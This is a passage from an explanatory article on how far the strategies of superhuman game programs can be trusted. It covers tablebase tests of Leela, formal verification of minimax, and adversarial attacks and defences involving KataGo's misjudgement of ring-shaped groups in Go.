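|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 93 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four | 2,306 | 35 | 12 | 4 |
| Five | 18,573 | 857 | 516 | 278 |

Search removed most of the mistakes. Those that remained with 400 simulations were mainly in positions where the win or the losing alternative takes many moves to play out. Error rates rise steeply with the number of pieces, although the five-piece figures come from a single endgame chosen partly for its difficulty. Neither study measured how often Leela delays a win, so the low error rates do not show that it would complete every win within the 50-move limit.

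More search can also make a choice worse for a long time. In one five-piece position, the network's policy gave the highest probability to a winning rook move. After 36 simulations the search switched to a king move that only draws, and it did not settle on a winning move again until about 80,000 simulations, 100 times the number AlphaZero used per move in training. An observer without the tablebase would have had good reason to trust the king move, because the search kept choosing it for tens of thousands of simulations.

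Results also depend on the version of the network. Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, tested a later release of Leela without search on 17 endgames. They too counted only mistakes that changed the result, and found them in 1.32% of won positions and 1.07% of drawn ones. With king and queen against king, this release missed 0.96% of the wins, whereas the strong network in the earlier study missed none. The researchers matched both engines to a rating of 2,850, which may explain part of the difference.

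Go has no equivalent of tablebases because its board fills up instead of emptying. But some late endgames divide into separate regions that a program can solve individually, then combine the results mathematically. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* (Haque, Husna and colleagues, 2024) describes a test on 120 positions that White wins by half a point with best play. An exact solver won all 120 as White against KataGo. When KataGo played White against the solver, with 100 simulations per move, it lost 11. In another test position, a forced win with only one winning move, KataGo had not found that move after 200,000 simulations and estimated the chance of winning at 30–34%. The positions derive from puzzles built by mathematicians, so the results do not give an error rate for ordinary games, where trained opponents have exposed other failures.

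These oracles cover few of the strategies that experts most want to check. A proof for the bishop's detour in the grandmaster study would have to follow every defence from a crowded board to checkmate or a tablebase position.

### Proving that the search is correct

Formal verification uses a computer to check a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. *Formal Verification of Minimax Algorithms* (Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering, 2025) applies it to more than 15 versions of minimax search using Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.

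The hardest versions limit the depth of the search and store earlier results to avoid repeating work. A stored result may come from a deeper search than the current one, so the right answer is not obvious. Wesselink and colleagues require the answer to be justified by some tree that contains every line to the chosen depth. The tree may go deeper from some positions, but only if it includes every move available there.

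They proved that a version described on Wikipedia meets this requirement. For a related algorithm published in 1986, they found a counterexample in which the search returns 2, although the only trees that satisfy the requirement give 1 or 4. A stored bound makes the algorithm skip a reply worth 1. A looser requirement might suit this algorithm, but that question is still open. The example shows that verification can find subtle faults in a search.

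Such a proof takes the evaluation of positions as given. In simplified form, it concerns the rule

$$V_0(s)=e(s),\qquad V_d(s)=\max_a\big[-V_{d-1}(s_a)\big]$$

where $e(s)$ is the evaluation for the side to move at the edge of the search, and $s_a$ is the position after move $a$. The proof holds whatever numbers $e$ produces. Suppose that a network values move A at 0.1 and move B at 0.4, but A in fact wins by force and B only draws. A verified search correctly returns B as the move with the higher value, and the player misses the win.

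Search does not magnify evaluation errors in this setting. If every evaluation at the edge of the search is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value, so is the final result, and the choice is right whenever the best move is better than the others by more than $2\varepsilon$. But testing a learned value on sample chess positions cannot establish a useful $\varepsilon$, because an untested position might have a large error. Mistaking a drawn position for a certain win is already an error of 1 on a scale from −1 to 1. AlphaZero's search also averages values and leaves many replies unexamined, so a proof about minimax would not apply to it directly.

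### Results that need no opponent

Some systems descended from AlphaZero produce results that anyone can check without understanding how the system found them. AlphaTensor, which DeepMind presented in 2022, looks for ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications of individual numbers. It treats the task as a single-player game in which each move adds a multiplication to the method.

The standard method for two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a scheme with seven. It obtains the lower-left entry of the answer from two of them:

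$$(a_{21}+a_{22})\,b_{11}+a_{22}\,(b_{21}-b_{11})=a_{21}b_{11}+a_{22}b_{21}$$

The right-hand side is the definition of that entry, so expanding the brackets proves that this part of the scheme is correct. For 4×4 matrices, applying Strassen's scheme twice takes 49 multiplications. AlphaTensor found a scheme with 47 for arithmetic modulo 2, in which 1 + 1 = 0. To confirm it, a computer checks that

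$$\sum_{r=1}^{47}u_i^{(r)}\,v_j^{(r)}\,w_k^{(r)}=T_{ijk}$$

for all $16^3=4{,}096$ combinations of $i$, $j$ and $k$. The numbers $u$, $v$ and $w$ describe the scheme. $T_{ijk}$ is 1 if the product of entry $i$ of the first matrix and entry $j$ of the second belongs in entry $k$ of the answer, and 0 otherwise.

This check is short because one example proves that a scheme with 47 multiplications exists, and there are no opponent's replies to consider. Proving that no scheme uses fewer multiplications would again require ruling out every alternative, and AlphaTensor's output does not do that. Soon after its release, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer reduced AlphaTensor's 5×5 scheme for the same arithmetic from 96 multiplications to 95. In 2025 another DeepMind system, AlphaEvolve, found a 4×4 scheme with 48 multiplications that works for complex numbers.

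AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced in 2024, searches for mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. As in AlphaZero, a learned network guides the search, but its estimates are not part of the finished proof. A wrong estimate of a promising step may slow the search or keep it from finding a proof, but it won't make Lean accept a false one. However, Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means the same as the original problem, and people translated the Olympiad problems by hand.

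## What do defeats of superhuman Go programs reveal?

Where exact oracles do not reach, people usually trust a strategy because the program that plays it beats everyone. Let $w(o)$ be the program's expected score against an opponent $o$. A record of results estimates the first of these quantities, but the strategy is sound only if the second is high too:

$$\mathbb{E}_{o\sim D}[w(o)]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_o w(o)$$

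A Go program's strength can be measured by its average score against the kinds of opponents it has met, or by its score against the opponent best able to beat it. In self-play, the opponent is the same network, which cannot exploit an error that it also makes. Researchers have therefore trained opponents to look for such errors, mostly in KataGo.

### Capture, eyes and rings

Go players place stones on the intersections of a 19×19 grid. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A group is permanently safe if it encloses two separate empty spaces, known as eyes, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. A group without two eyes has to connect to a safe group or capture some of the stones around it before its own liberties run out.

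The cyclic weakness involves a group of stones that forms a closed ring around enemy stones. If the opponent also surrounds the ring from outside, it can run out of liberties like any other group. KataGo often evaluates the ring as safe until just before the capture, even when a human beginner might find the saving move.

### An opponent trained against KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, which first appeared in 2022, trained an attacker much as AlphaZero trains, with three changes:

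- The attacker plays against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself, and learns only from its own moves.
- When the attacker searches, it takes the opponent's replies from KataGo's policy. It can query KataGo's network but cannot read its parameters.
- KataGo gets stronger in stages, first through later checkpoints and then through more search.

The first attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, by inducing it to pass too early. Under the computer scoring rules, KataGo then got no points for areas that still contained hopeless enemy stones. Lan and colleagues objected that KataGo would have won under the usual human scoring. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, which stopped the attack completely. They trained a second attacker against this restricted version, and it learned to capture rings. The second attacker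 also beat KataGo without the restriction, as the table shows.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

Ten million visits is 12,500 times the number of simulations AlphaZero used per move in training, and takes over an hour per move on a fast home computer. The last figure comes from only 50 games, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, roughly 58% to 84%, but even the lower end is a very poor result for a program that no human can normally beat.

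The attacker ranked as a novice on a public Go server, and an inexperienced member of the team beat it. Yet the attacker beats KataGo, which beats amateurs, who beat the attacker. Elo ratings cannot represent this cycle because they place all players on a single scale of strength. If KataGo is 3,000 points above a novice, the Elo formula gives the novice one win in about 30 million games.

Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those rates are low, but the attacker was still predicting KataGo's replies. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and learned to win without a computer's help:

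1. Place some stones that the program will surround, so that its own stones form a ring.
2. Surround the ring from outside.
3. Make the capture certain before the program defends, while keeping enough of the rest of the board to win.

Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program on the server, and also won after giving it nine free stones at the start. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each searched with 100,000 visits per move. These wins are clearer evidence than the grandmaster study that an expert can learn a program's strategy, because Pelrine used the strategy to win whole games against several opponents.

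AlphaZero has a similar problem. Wang and colleagues report that an attacker developed by Timbers and colleagues won 90% of games against a replica of AlphaZero without search and 65% against one with 800 simulations. Wang and colleagues estimate that the replica with search was between the level of a top-300 professional and slightly better than Lee Sedol.

### Why more search is not enough

In a typical lost game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

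More search does help KataGo. Pelrine picked ten positions from games that KataGo had lost to an earlier version of the attacker, each the last point at which KataGo could still have won. With 1,600 visits KataGo chose a losing move in all ten, and with 500,000 it found a winning move in eight. But the final attacker, which had trained against KataGo with more search, set its traps further ahead. On average, the capture came 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win when KataGo used little search, and 8.4 moves after it when KataGo used 10 million visits. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move with a billion.

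An explanation drawn from the search tree would accurately describe how the program chose such a move without showing that the move was good, because the values in the tree come from a network that misjudges the ring of stones.

### What the activations showed

To find where the error arises, Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on pairs of positions that differ by one or two stones. The ring is complete in one position and has a gap in the other. The gap doesn't change the best move or which groups survive, but it can greatly change KataGo's evaluation.

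The clearest difference was in layer 26, which has 256 channels, each with one number for every point on the board. Two or three of these channels differed across the whole board. The same channels differed between the original network and a later version that had trained on ring positions. The difference disappeared when both positions in a pair had a broken ring, so not every change of stones produces it.

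This finding locates a symptom of the error but does not explain the error's cause. The original and retrained networks began to diverge in earlier layers, and Wang and colleagues say the channels in layer 26 may not be the root cause. They did not test whether changing those channels improved KataGo's evaluation, and they examined only three pairs with a complete ring and one control pair.

David Wu, KataGo's developer, has proposed an explanation for the network's errors on ring-shaped groups. The network is convolutional, so information about liberties and eyes travels along a group in small steps from layer to layer. In a ring, this information can return to where it started, and the network may count the same liberties again. Wu gave some evidence for this in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*. He edited positions and watched KataGo's predictions of who would own each point at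 the end of the game. The large error appeared when an added connection closed the ring, but not when he only surrounded a group or made other changes that left the correct result the same. Wu said the explanation was definitely not proven.

### Three defences

Since December 2022, a small share of KataGo's self-play games, initially 0.08%, has started from ring positions that Wu selected. By May 2023, the original attacker won only 5.9% of games against the new network without search, and none of 400 games against it with search. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

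Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks and added two of their own. One alternates between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The other replaces the convolutional network with a vision transformer. The team then trained new attackers against each defended program.

| Defence | Search by the defended program | Won by a new attacker | Type of attack |
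|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | 512 visits | 91% | Gift |
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 visits | 65% | Cyclic |
| Ring positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 visits | 56% | Cyclic |
| Nine rounds, last attacker in the series | 65,536 visits | 42% | Cyclic |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 512 visits | 81% | Cyclic |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 visits | 78% | Cyclic |

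All three defences failed against new attackers, but to different degrees. The December 2023 network's losses to the cyclic attack fell to 27% at 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, the team's own summary. After nine rounds of training, the separately trained attacker won 81% of games when the program used 512 visits and 4% when it used 4,096. The first two defences worked well against the attackers they had trained on but failed when an attacker could adapt to them.

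The transformer result counts against Wu's mechanism as a full explanation, since a transformer does not have to pass information along a group step by step. The mechanism could still apply to KataGo, because two kinds of network can make the same mistake for different reasons. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is a lack of varied opponents in self-play, but they did not test this by training a network in another way.

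Most of the successful attacks were cyclic, partly because Tseng and colleagues started many of the attackers as copies of earlier cyclic ones. Two attackers started from a checkpoint that had not yet learned to use rings. One found the gift attack, and the other still learned to use a ring. Sample games on the page *Iterated adversarial training* show this second attacker first inducing KataGo to place stones in pairs with gaps between them, a shape that is often efficient in normal play.

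Wu gave a further reason in a comment on a copy of *Beyond the Board*. Rings vary in size, in their eyes and liberties, and in whether the stones inside them can survive, so the number of combinations is enormous. These rings are rare in self-play, and what the network learns about ordinary groups does not carry over to them well enough. An attacker needs only one combination that works and then gains little by finding others, so training against it corrects only a few of the cases.

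KataGo's training site announced new software and more networks in May and June 2025, after these tests, but the announcements do not show whether rings are still a problem. The May 2024 network is the latest with available results against a newly trained attacker, so it is unknown how vulnerable the 2025 and 2026 networks are.

### Stones that should not matter

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, looked for single positions in which a program goes wrong. They took positions from recorded games and added one or two meaningless stones, mostly in territory that already belonged to one side. To judge the results they used KataGo's strongest network with 800 simulations. With $V$ and $Q$ as this judge's winning probabilities, from 0 to 1, an altered position $s'$ counts as a success if

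$$|V(s)-V(s')|\le 0.1\qquad\text{and}\qquad |Q(s',a')-V(s')|\ge 0.5$$

Here $s$ is the original position and $a'$ is the move that the tested program chooses in $s'$. The extra stones must hardly change the chance of winning, but $a'$ must change it by at least 50 percentage points. The program must also have chosen a good move in $s$.

The table shows the share of 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games in which Lan and colleagues found such a position for KataGo.

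| KataGo's simulations | One added stone | Up to two added stones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (network alone) | 84% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% |

The paper's abstract gives 58% for two stones and 50 simulations, but its table lists that figure for attacks on the value estimate. Each of these percentages is the share of games with at least one failure among the altered positions, which averaged about 600,000 per game, and not an error rate. The results show that positions that cause failures exist in most games, but not that a player would often meet one.

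Three amateur players checked a sample of 100 cases and quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them. They could identify all the bad moves by networks without search, but only 70% of the bad moves by programs with search, because those mistakes were subtler.

Wang and colleagues object that the altered positions are unrealistic, because KataGo's input includes recent moves and the added stones make it look as if KataGo had just played a pointless one. An opponent who could force KataGo to play a chosen move would also have easier ways to win. This is a good objection to treating the positions as a practical threat, but they still reveal that the network relies heavily on the last move, as Lan and colleagues noticed. When they averaged its policy over two orders of the same moves, the success rate with one added stone fell from 84% to 58%. An explanation that mentions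 only the stones on the board would therefore leave out part of what determined KataGo's choice.

### Trust on average and in the worst case

If a dangerous ring arose in one in 10,000 ordinary games and KataGo lost every such game, its overall win rate would fall by at most 0.01 percentage points, too little to notice. But KataGo loses most of its games against an opponent who builds rings on purpose. A player who uses it to review ordinary games can reasonably rely on its overall win rate.

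Strong average performance is less reassuring for someone who wants to know whether an unfamiliar strategy is sound. The opponent chooses the replies, so a refutation may lead through positions that self-play rarely reaches, even if AlphaZero often plays the strategy and its network has seen the usual continuations many times. The attacks on KataGo show that such refutations can exist, and that neither a search with millions of visits nor years of further training is certain to find them.

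Agreement between programs is also weaker evidence that a judgement is correct than it seems, because programs that learned in much the same way can share an error. Wu tested Leela Zero and ELF on ring positions and found the same misjudgement in both.

All this evidence comes from Go, apart from a small test by Lan and colleagues on the related game NoGo. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. The defences made attacks take more compute, and Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually remove the vulnerability.

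### Did any interpretability method find the flaw first?

People knew about part of the problem before the attack. In the forum thread, Wu recalls that people first noticed the weakness with rings in about 2020 or 2021, but does not say how. Watching ownership predictions while editing a position is a simple interpretability method that isolates the error well, but Wu does not date those experiments, so they may have come after the discovery. Wang and colleagues learned of the weakness only after training their attacker, and they report that nobody had known an opponent could exploit it consistently.

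Human reasoning also exposed a different flaw. Before the project began, team member Michael Dennis had built a board on which Black wins by following the simple rule of connecting two black groups whenever White threatens to separate them. KataGo, playing both sides, lost as Black 40% of the time. This board helped inspire the search for an attacker.

No method that reads a network's activations found the ring weakness before the attack exposed it. Until then, researchers had little reason to label rings for a linear probe, and ordinary games would have supplied few examples. Wang and colleagues examined KataGo's activations only after the attack had revealed which positions to compare. Similarly, researchers traced a chess network's blind spot by starting from a position where the network's preference was visibly wrong.

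In the gift attack, KataGo gives up two stones in a shape that is usually harmless because it can capture one stone back. Here, a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. The analysis again came after the attack. Wu took positions the attack had produced, changed the repetition rule in the network's input, and found that its predictions stayed the same. The predictions did not account for a rule that decided the game, probably because the rule almost never matters in that shape.
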